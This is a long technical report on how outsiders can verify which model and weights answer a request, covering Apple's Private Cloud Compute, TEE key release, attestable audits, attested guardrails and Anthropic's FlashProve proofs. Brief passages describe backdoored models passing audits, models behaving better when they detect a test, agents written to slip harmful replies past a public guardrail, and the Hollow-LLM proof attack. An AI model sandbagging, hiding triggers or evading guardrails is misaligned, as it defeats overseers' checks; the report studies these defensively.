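Adapters help determine the answer. According to Dittmar and colleagues, a request names a model, an adapter and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. They used a base model called "instruct_server_v1.base". Apple could change the files behind such names.

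If the log covers the weights and adapters, any change to them requires a new entry, so a researcher would see that something had changed, though probably not what. Otherwise, Apple could replace a model without leaving a public record. Researchers couldn't find out which is true by running the real model on their own machines, because Apple says the research environment runs "demonstration models".

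The only option left to outsiders is to test the replies, which is hard on PCC because Apple offers no general chat interface. Dittmar and colleagues had to disable security protections on a Mac to send their own prompts. Each long-lived token allowed only about 1,000 requests a day, so they extracted up to six from each of several devices in their laboratory.

They used this access to run standard benchmarks between December 2025 and early March 2026, and repeated some requests to check whether the model had changed. The results stayed the same, even though Apple and Google had announced a new model in January. This is reasonable evidence against a large change, but weaker evidence against a small one, such as quantization.

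They also compared the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with Apple's published results. The model scored noticeably lower when they gave it five worked examples first, the method Apple used in 2024. When they asked it to reason step by step instead, it scored between Apple's 2024 and 2025 figures. One of their four possible explanations was that Apple serves a slightly different model from the one it tested, perhaps an optimised version, but they thought differences in configuration were more likely to be the main cause. Published hashes of the tested and served weights would have shown whether the weights differed.

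### The move to Google Cloud

Apple fills almost every role in attesting its own servers. It designs the chip, vouches for it, writes the server software, supplies the reference values and writes the program on the phone that checks them. Trail of Bits objected in 2024 that attestation gives users only limited guarantees when Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys".

On June 8, 2026, Apple announced that it would run its most demanding requests in Google's data centres, using models it had built with technology behind Google's Gemini. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. InfoQ (2026) reports that the original servers keep running alongside the new hardware. Apple says the five requirements are unchanged, and adds protections beyond those of an ordinary confidential virtual machine.

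Private Cloud Compute requires a second root of trust for any component that could leak user data if compromised, so at least two independent vendors must back that component's software attestation. An attacker who obtained one vendor's signing keys could forge only part of the evidence. Apple's post doesn't list which vendors cover which components. The rule may not extend to the weights, since a cheaper substitute model wouldn't necessarily leak anything.

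Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. Like the software log, it is append-only, so nobody can remove or rewrite an entry without detection. A valid quote shows that a genuine chip signed it, but an attacker could buy a genuine chip and tamper with the server around it. With the ledger, Apple can also check whether a given machine belongs in the fleet. Apple doesn't say in the post whether outsiders can read the ledger.

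Apple also treats the firmware and the host's operating system as software that it must publish and attest, because it doesn't rely only on the hardware to isolate the virtual machine from its host. This is partly because an operator with access to the host might infer secrets through side channels. A separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys, away from outside input.

These measures reduce Apple's dependence on any single chip maker and on Google as the host. They only partly answer Trail of Bits' objection, because Apple devices still trust only software Apple has approved. Intel, Nvidia and Google can help show that a server is running the approved release, but Apple decides which release to approve and which weights to serve with it. The original objection still applies to servers with Apple's own chips.

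### What followed the announcement

Apple warned that the Google Cloud service would reach the full set of protections gradually, during a preview over the summer. It did not say which were active at the start, so early users couldn't tell from the announcement how much of the design applied to them. Apple also promised to publish all the programs, give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, and update the security guide later in the year.

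Later in June, Ivan Krstić, who heads Apple's security engineering, gave more detail at the Confidential Computing Summit. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that he ranked cloud AI systems on four levels:

| Level | What the operator provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mostly policies and promises |
| 1 | A sealed environment that auditors can inspect, with measured start-up and tamper-resistant logs |
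| 2 | Public verification, anonymous access and protection against targeting individual users |
| 3 | Defences against sophisticated side-channel attacks and tampered hardware, with less trust in the cloud company |

Apple ranks its own system highest. No level in the published summary requires the operator to identify the model, so a service could presumably reach level 3 while keeping its weights and any changes to them secret.

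The security guide has changed since then. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists an update on July 7, which added 45 sentences, and another on August 14. ConductAtlas judged that the July update expanded the documentation but didn't change how the system works. None of the chapter titles or summaries ConductAtlas captured that day mentions Google Cloud, Nvidia or TDX. InfoQ also reported in July that the guide's update for the expanded service was still to come.

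*Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reported in August that Apple had rewarded a researcher for finding a flaw in PCC. Ernst & Young also audited the controls on PCC's provisioning system, according to Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026). The audit covered May 2025 to April 2026, before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud.

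The expansion also prompted a thread on Apple's developer forum, *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, which asked what evidence developers and users could get about where a given request ran. It also asked whether Apple's original guarantees held on every vendor's hardware. The thread had no reply in June 2026. Apple's announcement promises the same requirements everywhere but offers no way to find out where an individual request ran, and InfoQ noted that Apple had not disclosed which Google Cloud regions it uses. A phone has to verify different evidence from an Apple chip than from an Intel one, so its software should be able to tell the two kinds of server apart, though this would not reveal which country the server was in.

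### Google's and WhatsApp's systems

Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for users' devices on Google's own TPU chips. For the first release, Google relied on an external auditor's review of the design and described further attestation and transparency as part of its roadmap. The auditor, NCC Group (2025), spent 21 person-days on the architecture and 64 on selected components, including the encryption, the relay that hides users' addresses and the transparency log. At that release, outsiders had to rely on Google's word for which Gemini model had answered. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a memory layer that protects users' data across their devices. WhatsApp's Private Processing, announced by Meta in 2025, similarly aims to run AI features on people's messages without letting Meta or WhatsApp read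 them, but an operator can do this without disclosing which model it runs.

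## Closed models, hidden system prompts and audited hashes

People without access to a closed model's weights can use the hash of those weights to check whether two machines hold the same model, but not to learn which model it is or whether it refuses dangerous requests. The same is true of a Modelwrap root for private weights. Someone with access to the weights has to determine those things, and the public needs a way to connect the findings to the hash.

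Developers have mostly put closed models into TEEs for reasons other than showing customers which model is answering, so the evidence often goes to someone else.

### Three parties and two aims

In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now Irregular, published design principles for serving models from TEEs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes three parties:

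- The model owner usually trained the model and wants to keep its weights and architecture secret.
- The data owner is the customer or end user, who wants to keep prompts and replies secret.
- The service provider, often a cloud company, supplies the machines and wants to assure the other two that it can see neither.

Each party treats the other two as possible attackers. A system can be designed to protect the data, the model, or both.

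Protecting customers' data and protecting the model don't require customers to learn which model is running. To protect the data, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting customers confirm that the program handling their prompts is the genuine inference system, but they list this check as optional. Customers who can't make it have to trust the model owner. To protect the model, the model owner must check that only an approved program can open the weights.

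Customers also learn little about the model from the approved program, which is a generic loader that decrypts the model's weights and runs them. The developer can't put secrets in the loader, because anyone who obtained it could extract them. The same loader can serve many models, and its measurement stays the same for all of them, so a customer who verifies the quote learns only that an approved loader is running. To identify the model, the loader would have to hash the decrypted weights and include that hash in the data the hardware signs.

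### Releasing the key to approved machines

A developer who rents servers has to store the weights on someone else's disks. With key release, those disks hold only an encrypted copy, and the machine can't decrypt it until it has passed attestation. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic works as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the decryption key to a key management service, along with a policy that lists the approved measurements.
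2. The cloud operator starts the TEE and copies the encrypted weights into it.
3. The loader creates a temporary key pair and sends the key service a quote that contains the public key.
4. The key service verifies the quote against the policy. If it passes, the service encrypts the weights' key to the loader's public key and returns it.
5. The loader decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts the model.

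The key service receives the evidence and acts for the developer. A customer might learn that a machine obtained a certain key, but only the developer knows which files that key decrypts.

The protection also depends on who can edit the policy. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could add another machine to the policy and decrypt the weights there. The cloud company could also bypass its own controls. The developer can instead run the key service on a separate machine, or inside a TEE so that the key never leaves protected memory. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the two highest of the RAND Corporation's security levels for model weights effectively require a key service inside a TEE. Developers must also remove old loaders from the policy, or an attacker could start a retired version with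 a known flaw and still receive the key.

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* applies key release to closed models that run on a customer's own servers. The model provider defines the approved software, and the customer decides which data goes in. Nvidia says the design doesn't protect against a malicious software image from the model provider. A customer could therefore own the server and the GPU and still be unable to tell which model the GPU is running.

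The policy can also be too coarse. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that in the company's version of Kubernetes, the launch measurement covers a whole server, including the software that starts containers, but not the containers themselves. Two containers on one server would have the same attestation, so either could claim the other's key. The company therefore ties each key to a particular container and its start-up arguments, and the same program with different arguments gets no key. Serving programs often take the number format as an argument, so this rule can also cover quantization. Here too, the developer sets the rule and benefits from it.

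In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, proposed an open standard for these policies, the Weight Custody Manifest, which also lets the developer withdraw access later. The company's chief platform officer said that existing products protect the customer from the model, whereas the new standard "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). Pogorelec found that the public demonstration runs in one ordinary Python process on synthetic evidence, and that the 91 checks in the test suite skip the GPU's cryptographic verification. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on a real H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers.

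### What a Cohere customer can check

On 16 September 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere added an encrypted tier to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer dedicated machines. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can see customers' data, as Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*. Customers of this service do receive evidence. Cohere's proxy, a small program that runs on the customer's side, sends a prompt only if the attestation passes.

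Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two ways to appraise the evidence. On AMD machines, the proxy sends a nonce, receives the raw evidence and appraises it on the customer's computer, while Nvidia's service checks the GPU. On Intel machines, Intel's attestation service appraises the evidence and issues a signed token, valid for a few minutes, which the proxy checks. These correspond respectively to Birkholz and colleagues' background-check and passport models. Each reply also comes with a certificate that the customer's software can verify.

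Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* lists the fields in detail:

| Group | What the customer can check | Does it identify the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Type of TEE, debugging switched off, firmware security level, launch measurement | No |
| GPU | Card model, secure boot, debugging switched off, firmware matches Nvidia's reference values, driver version | No |
| Software | Boot chain, kernel, hash of the root file system, policy on which containers may run | Only if the weights are inside a measured image |
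| Policy | Which approved policy matched, its version and its hash | Only as far as the measurements it lists |

No field in the table is a hash of the weights. Cohere doesn't say whether the weights are part of a measured image, and its *Encryption & Key Management* covers only the keys that protect prompts, replies and memory. If Cohere loads the weights separately, it could change them without altering any value in the table. It could close this gap by protecting the disk that holds the model with dm-verity, which it already uses for the root file system and which Modelwrap uses for weights.

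Cohere publishes the approved policies as signed releases in a public repository and records them in a transparency log, so anyone can read which measurements are approved. But the quotes come from a private deployment and go to that deployment's customer, so a journalist or regulator can't confirm that a given vault runs the approved software unless the customer shares the evidence.

According to Cohere's *Supported Models*, every model in the encrypted tier runs on one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The list includes Cohere's own models and open models such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Customers could supplement the attestation with replay only for the open models.

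### Running the audit inside a TEE

An auditor could supply what the bare hash lacks, but audits of closed models run into mutual distrust. Developers don't want to hand over the weights, and auditors don't want to hand over the test, because a developer could train the model on it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose that both sides send their secrets to a TEE that neither controls. Despite the similar title, the paper is unrelated to Imamura's *Attestable Audit*. The design has three stages:

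1. **Preparation (optional).** A TEE starts from public software, creates a key pair and publishes a quote containing the public key. The developer verifies the quote and uploads the weights, encrypted to that key. If the model is too large for the audit machine, the TEE makes a quantized copy. It signs the hashes of the original and the copy together, so that others can see that one came from the other.
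2. **Audit.** A new TEE publishes its own quote. The developer uploads the model and the auditor uploads the test code and questions, all encrypted. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the test code or the model from interfering with the rest of the software. It publishes a single overall score, plus a signed statement that ties the score to the model's hash and the test's hash. Both go into a transparency log.
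3. **Use.** The TEE that will serve customers downloads the signed statements and includes them in its own attestation. The developer then uploads the weights, and the TEE shuts down if their hash doesn't match the statements. For every reply, the TEE signs the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the score.

A customer who verifies the last signature knows, without ever seeing the weights, that the model that produced the reply is the one that got the score. The customer can keep the signed reply as evidence. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose operator has to show a court after an accident that the model driving it had passed its audit. The scheme would also reveal honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

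The paper's text describes the score as bound to the two hashes, but in the pseudocode for the audit stage the signature covers only the hashes. An implementation has to sign the score too, because otherwise somebody could publish a genuine signature next to a better score.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's form of TEE, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), XSum (summarising) and ToxicChat (responses to toxic messages and to attempts to get round a model's safety training). The table compares the enclave with two ordinary set-ups.

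| | Enclave, 4-bit model | Same number of processor cores, no enclave, 4-bit model | L40S GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this figure is for a CPU without an enclave. Based on the prices in their table, running inference in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as on the GPU. Most of the gap comes from running a language model on a CPU, which Nitro Enclaves require. At 1.84 tokens a second, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours. They expect that GPUs with a confidential mode could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they didn't build that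 version.

### What the signed score carries over

The signature establishes that a particular file got a particular score on a particular test. For an evaluator, this is an improvement over a published report, which a customer cannot connect to the endpoint. How much the score reveals about the model's behaviour depends on the test.

Any score from a limited sample is uncertain. In the enclave, 12 of the 500 replies to ToxicChat were toxic, or 2.4%. By the usual statistical estimate, the model's true rate on prompts of that kind could be between about 1.4% and 4.1%. The signature guarantees both counts but doesn't narrow that range.

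Backdoors are harder to deal with than small sample sizes. If the auditor doesn't know the trigger, even 500,000 ordinary prompts will probably miss it, and the served model will match the audited hash with the backdoor intact. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would also get a valid signature on a misleading score.

A TEE allows the test to stay secret, which makes it harder for the developer to train for it. The prototype's benchmarks are public, so they don't have this benefit. Secrecy also requires more trust from the customer. Schnabl and colleagues assume that auditors share their code and questions only with regulators, so the customer sees the hash of a secret model, the hash of a secret test and a number. To interpret the number, the customer has to trust the auditor's description of the test, or the regulator who approved it.

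The optional first stage creates another gap, because the audit may cover the quantized copy while customers get the full model. The signed link between the two hashes is meant to justify this, and Schnabl and colleagues treat the copy's score as an approximation of the original's. In their results, the 4-bit model in the enclave scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit model on the GPU, although the set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in. For general knowledge, the error is probably harmless, since the score understates the better model. For safety tests, the copy could score better or worse than the original, and a dishonest developer could try to train weights that behave well at 4 bits and badly at 16. Customers are better off if the audited hash and the served hash are the same, which requires hardware that can run the full model during the audit.

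All of this depends on the hardware vendor, which for the prototype is Amazon. The parties could repeat every stage on several vendors' TEEs, so that each customer can rely on whichever vendor they trust. But each extra TEE would handle the secret weights and the secret test, so a flaw in any one TEE could leak both.

### The text in front of the model

Another limitation is that the data signed in the third stage have no entry for a system prompt that the operator adds. They consist of the model's hash, the user's prompt, the reply and the score. An endpoint that runs the audited weights with a different system prompt may behave quite differently from the audited model. In the prototype, each benchmark had its own system prompt. The one for ToxicChat told the model that it was a helpful assistant and should respond to the user's message.

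Attestation can cover a system prompt. The prompt is a short text, and an operator can bring it under the measurement in several ways:

- The operator writes it into a measured file, such as the configuration file in Tinfoil's design.
- The operator passes it to the model server as a start-up argument that an attested policy fixes.
- The operator puts only a salted hash of the prompt in the measured configuration, and the measured software refuses any prompt that doesn't match.
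- The software signs a hash of the prompt with each reply, as Duddu and He's system does.

With the first two, anyone who can read the configuration can read the prompt. The other two keep the text secret, and the customer learns only whether it has changed. A cryptographic proof of inference can also cover a hidden prompt, but again the customer learns only whether it has changed.

Microsoft's cloud service Azure has the mechanisms needed for the second option. *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* (Russinovich, 2024) describes a policy that lists which containers a virtual machine may run, along with each one's command, environment variables, mounted files and privileges. The machine measures the policy, and a key service checks the measurement before giving the machine the key that decrypts customers' prompts. This is key release again, but for customers' data instead of the developer's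 weights. Customers receive evidence about the key service and its release policy, and outside auditors can read the history of policies in a transparency ledger.

A prompt that Azure passed as a command or an environment variable would fall under this policy. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, states that Azure's policy specifies the approved versions of the model, runtime and system prompt, but Russinovich doesn't mention system prompts. Bicakci also says the service runs on Intel's TDX, while Microsoft describes it as running on AMD's SEV-SNP, so Bicakci's summary isn't reliable on such details. It is safer to conclude that Azure could attest a prompt than that it does.

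On Azure, the customer's software encrypts the request and only the TEE can decrypt it, so the load balancers and other servers along the way can't insert text. Any system prompt must therefore come from either the customer's own application or software inside the TEE. Microsoft requires that software to appear in the ledger before it goes into use, but some OpenAI models run on proprietary code that outsiders can't read. For that code, Russinovich relies instead on showing that the sandbox limits what it can send out. This protects customers' data but doesn't reveal what instructions the code adds.

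The service also provides little evidence so far of how this would work for a chatbot. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026), a set of conference slides, still lists confidential inferencing as a preview, and only with Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes speech.

Developers keep prompts secret mainly for two reasons. A prompt may hold much of the work that went into a product, and a competitor could copy it in seconds. People could also exploit a prompt if they knew what it said. Bicakci considers a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. If applicants knew the scoring instructions, they could tailor their applications to the model instead of describing good research.

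Prompts also change often. A developer can rewrite one in minutes without retraining the model, and many include details that vary by request, such as the date, the user's settings or the available tools. If the measurement covers the whole prompt, every change produces a new measurement that somebody has to publish and, for a strict client, review. Russinovich considers it impractical to wait for every user to approve each software update, and prompts change more easily than software. One workable compromise is to measure the fixed part of the prompt, including named blanks for the parts that vary, and sign the completed prompt with each reply.

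Bicakci proposes a design that would suit many hidden prompts. For each application, the agency's TEE signs a bundle that links a hash of the submitted file, a hash of the cleaned-up text that the model read, a measurement of the model and scoring instructions, and the result. The applicant never sees the instructions, but an auditor or appeals board may see them and can check that the agency used the declared version on the unaltered application. Bicakci has not tested the design in practice. One weakness is that the software that strips hidden text from the application runs outside the TEE, so an auditor has to repeat that step to confirm that the two hashes belong to the same application. Bicakci notes that the bundle can't show that the decision was a good one.

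### Proving that a filter ran

A customer may care less about what a hidden prompt contains than about what it could make the model do. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) keep the prompt private and attest a safety filter, or guardrail, instead. They consider an online AI agent whose developer is a stranger to its users and advertises safety checks they can't see.

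The developer runs a public wrapper program inside a TEE, and everything the agent receives and sends passes through the wrapper's open-source guardrail. The hardware measures the wrapper at launch, before the developer loads the private agent and its system prompt, so the measurement doesn't cover them. For each reply, the TEE signs the measurement together with a hash of the user's message and the reply. A user who checks the signature and compares the measurement with the published code learns that this guardrail processed the reply, whatever the hidden instructions were.

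Jin and colleagues tested the system on AWS Nitro Enclaves with the open-source agent OpenClaw, using GPT-5.1 as its language model. In simulated attacks, verification caught all 10 attempts to alter the guardrail code, all 100 to change a byte in the attestation and all 100 to alter a reply. Generating replies and running the guardrails took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. Each attestation added about a tenth of a second, and checking one took about 5 milliseconds. The server they used cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run the same agent, mainly because the enclave has to hold the entire guardrail software in memory.

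Jin and colleagues warn that the result doesn't prove safety, since guardrails make mistakes. In their tests, the content filter Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 59% of the examples it flagged were unsafe. Users can verify the guardrail only if its code is public, so a dishonest developer can study it and write an agent whose harmful replies get through. A financial news agent could then show a valid proof along with misleading advice. If the developer can load code as well as text, the private agent might also attack the wrapper from inside the enclave, so Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts and other material that the machine can't execute.

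The experiment also shows that an attested guardrail can depend on a model whose weights are unverified. The wrapper ran in the TEE, but both language models ran elsewhere and answered through ordinary APIs, with Llama Guard reached through OpenRouter. The signed evidence shows that the wrapper sent the text to a service offering Llama Guard 3 and acted on the answer, but not which weights produced that answer. The wrapper can verify that it has reached the genuine service, but Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust that service. A developer could avoid this for the guardrail by running the filter's open weights inside the attested machine, which would then need to be larger.

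## Anthropic's inference verification and the FlashProve proofs

A TEE can tie a reply to secret weights, but the customer has to trust the chip maker. Since the spring of 2026, Anthropic has been working on other ways to show which weights produced a reply. One is FlashProve, which replaces the chip maker's signature with a mathematical proof that anyone can check. It is a research prototype, and its published tests used an open model from Meta. Anthropic also has a system that checks its own live traffic, but outsiders don't see the results.

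### Signed tokens inside Anthropic

By April 2026 Anthropic had chosen two ambitious security projects for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of the company's safety goals. One tests how much productivity the company would lose by working under extreme security, on networks cut off from the outside. The other, then called "provable inference", was meant to tie outputs to a specific set of weights. Anthropic planned to finish the first phase by May 15, but moved the deadline to September 30 to work on general security improvements first.

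On October 19, Anthropic announced a prototype that runs on production inference systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic. The signatures had already revealed one fault, which Anthropic described as extremely rare and benign. Anthropic also renamed the project "inference verification", explaining that the old name suggested a narrower approach than it believes is necessary. Its aim is high assurance in the integrity of the token stream, which it said several methods could provide.

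The roadmap doesn't explain how the signing or the weights check works. If a server signs tokens as it produces them, the next machine can detect any change in transit, whether from an intruder or a hardware fault. But the signature doesn't show that the tokens were right when the server signed them. During the compiler bug of August 2025, for example, Anthropic's servers could have validly signed badly chosen tokens. To check the weights as well, Anthropic could replay some requests on a separate server, as Rinberg and colleagues proposed in 2025.

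Only Anthropic appears able to check these signatures today. The roadmap describes them as covering internal traffic and doesn't mention a public key, an outside auditor or any evidence for customers. The dated goals Anthropic listed on October 19 include no further step for the project. The one fault the project caught shows that the signatures are in use, but gives little idea of how many faults they would miss.

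### How a proof of inference works

Anthropic published FlashProve on November 2 with researchers from MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and StarkWare, a company that works on cryptographic proofs. Rinberg is the first author listed on the announcement, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The method has three stages:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights.
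2. It runs the model and sends the customer the reply.
3. It then works through the computation again on a GPU and produces a proof. The customer's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the reply.

The proof is a zkSNARK, a type of zero-knowledge proof. It shows that the provider did the computation correctly but reveals nothing else about it, such as the weights. The proof is much shorter than the computation, and the customer can check it without a GPU or the weights.

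Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, shows how someone can check a long computation quickly. Suppose a provider claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications of single numbers. The checker can instead pick a list of 1,000 random numbers, *r*, and test whether

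*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

This takes only three million multiplications. If *C* is correct, the two sides always match. If any entry is wrong and all the numbers are whole numbers modulo a prime *p*, the chance that they still match is at most 1/*p*. For a prime close to 2⁶⁴, that is about one in 18 quintillion.

The checker has to pick *r* after the provider has fixed *C*, because otherwise the provider could construct a wrong *C* that passes. To avoid a live exchange, the provider hashes its work and derives the random numbers from the hash, so changing an entry in *C* also changes *r*. A dishonest provider can keep trying new entries until one passes, but each attempt is so unlikely to pass that this is impractical.

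When the weights are secret, the provider takes two more steps. It encodes the weights with enough redundancy that checking a few random positions in the encoded copy can expose a result that doesn't fit the commitment. It also mixes in random numbers, so the customer learns nothing about the weights from the positions the provider reveals.

This kind of test needs exact equality, but GPUs normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. FlashProve instead proves the computation of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers.

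### The speed of FlashProve

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its roughly 400 billion weights to produce each token. The work of proving grows with the number of weights used per token rather than the total. The software also loads the weights onto the GPU one layer at a time from the server's main memory, so a single Nvidia H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough.

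Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, give these figures:

| Step | Result on one H100 and 24 processor cores |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, for about 16 million requests |
| Commitment the customer downloads | 6.5 MB |
| Proving 24 requests together | 111 tokens a second, or 221 to 226 seconds per batch |
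| Proving one request alone | 17 tokens a second |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |

The speeds appear to count every token in a request, including the prompt. Twenty-four requests of 1,024 tokens contain 24,576 tokens, which divided by 221 seconds gives 111 tokens a second. At the slower speed, proving a single request takes about a minute. The customer can read the reply immediately and check it when the proof arrives.

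The commitment adds negligible overhead. At the batch speed, one GPU would need more than four years to prove 16 million requests. Song explains that commitments of this general kind can't be reused indefinitely, because every proof reveals a few more positions of the encoded weights and an outsider could eventually reconstruct them. A provider would then need a new commitment, and customers would need evidence that it represents the same weights.

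Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that one earlier system had generated proofs for Maverick, taking 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, or about 51 seconds per token. FlashProve is roughly 5,700 times faster in batches and 900 times faster on single requests, although the two tests may have used different hardware.

Other systems show how quickly the field has moved. *zkComposer* (2026) measured an older one, zkGPT, on a 192-core machine. Proving 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times the 0.095 seconds the model took to generate them. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports a talk in which Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how several groups had narrowed the gap between proving and generation time over two years. In August 2026 a start-up called Attestable, unrelated to the *Attestable Audits* paper, announced a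 prover that handles up to 16,000 tokens. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes its speed figures as early results on one H100.

### What "70 to 95 times" compares

According to press reports, proving takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Pogorelec gives more exact figures of about 72 times across all runs and 94 times at the heaviest load. The baseline was Maverick running on eight H100s in 8-bit floating point, using the serving program vLLM. Both figures are per GPU, so they already account for the eight cards.

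Song describes this baseline as prefill, the pass in which a model reads existing text. The numbers fit that description. If one GPU proves 111 tokens a second and this is 72 times slower than the baseline, the baseline is about 8,000 tokens a second per GPU, or 64,000 for the whole server. A model reads text much faster than it writes it, so proving would be less than 72 times slower than writing a reply. The ratio for a customer's request would depend on how much of it was prompt.

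The comparison also used different versions of Maverick. vLLM ran it at 8 bits, while FlashProve proved a whole-number version of the public 4-bit weights. If a company served the 8-bit version and published proofs for the 4-bit version, the proofs would not cover the model its customers use.

### What a FlashProve proof covers

A FlashProve proof covers one request of up to 1,024 tokens, which is too short for many uses. In one of Song's tests, a session with an AI agent grew to 18,506 tokens after 20 turns. According to Song, FlashProve also requires either greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token, or a fixed random seed. It does not handle hidden system prompts or hidden reasoning, so it suits cases where the checker already knows all the text the model received.

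Computing in whole numbers also causes a problem if the provider serves the model in the usual floating-point format, because the two versions can choose different tokens in long texts or when two tokens have nearly equal scores. The provider then can't prove a reply that it produced honestly. Song cites another proof system, SLP, whose simplified model chose the same token as the 32-bit original only about 85% of the time.

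Failed proofs can also leak information, since whether a proof succeeds depends on numbers inside the model that are supposed to stay secret. If a proof fails for one reply in a million, someone who sends a million prompts has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, and each failure reveals something about those numbers. The provider could avoid both problems by serving the whole-number version, if its quality and speed are good enough.

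A valid proof also doesn't show that the commitment belongs to the advertised model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that when the architecture is public and the weights are secret, the customer's software accepts a proof if some set of weights matches the commitment and makes that architecture produce the given output from the given input. The provider chooses the weights and, in Song's summary of the attack, can fill a large architecture with zeros or highly regular numbers so that it needs very little computation. The proofs would be valid even though the customer was paying for a large model and getting a small one.

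As with a hash of private weights, an evaluator can link the commitment to a tested model. In this case, the evaluator does so by checking a proof with each reply during the tests. Constantin reports that Anthropic sees this as one use for FlashProve.

In the design of *Sable* (2026), a registry publishes a commitment when a developer releases an open model, and anyone with the weights can recompute it to check that it matches. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each reveals parts of the computation, so a provider that used them for a closed model would eventually reveal the model. They are also large, at 106 to 477 MiB for the three models tested, and take 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core. Replay is also possible for open models, but the checker needs a machine big enough to run them.

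### How far to trust the software

Claude helped build FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the main security guarantees as proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The release contains two programs for checking FlashProve's output, one in C++ for everyday use and a slow one in Lean. The proofs establish that the Lean program accepts only statements covered by the security theorem. Pogorelec reports that the two programs agreed on every test.

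Anthropic doesn't promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug in it shouldn't let a false proof through, because the customer's software would reject the proof, but the bug could expose the weights.

Song adds that the Lean proofs of secrecy cover single requests but not yet batches. FlashProve reaches 111 tokens a second only in batches. A developer who wants formally verified protection for secret weights therefore has to prove requests one at a time, which is about six times slower.

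### Committing to more than the weights

Despite its name, FlashProve-Next isn't an Anthropic project. Song, an independent researcher, published it in the same month and aimed it at the parts of an endpoint that FlashProve leaves out. It works like this:

1. The provider publishes an identifier that commits to the weights as deployed, the number formats, the hidden prompts, the rule for choosing tokens and a rounding limit for each type of operation. A one-time setup proof shows that the commitment is properly formed.
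2. The provider serves the model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Added software records the numbers entering and leaving each matrix multiplication.
3. After the reply, the provider commits to this record.
4. A hash of the record's commitment, the request and the reply determines which pieces of the computation to check.
5. For each piece, the proof recalculates the result from the recorded inputs and the committed weights. It shows that the recorded output is within the rounding limit.

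Every check starts from recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from one layer to the next, and Song doesn't need a whole-number copy of the model.

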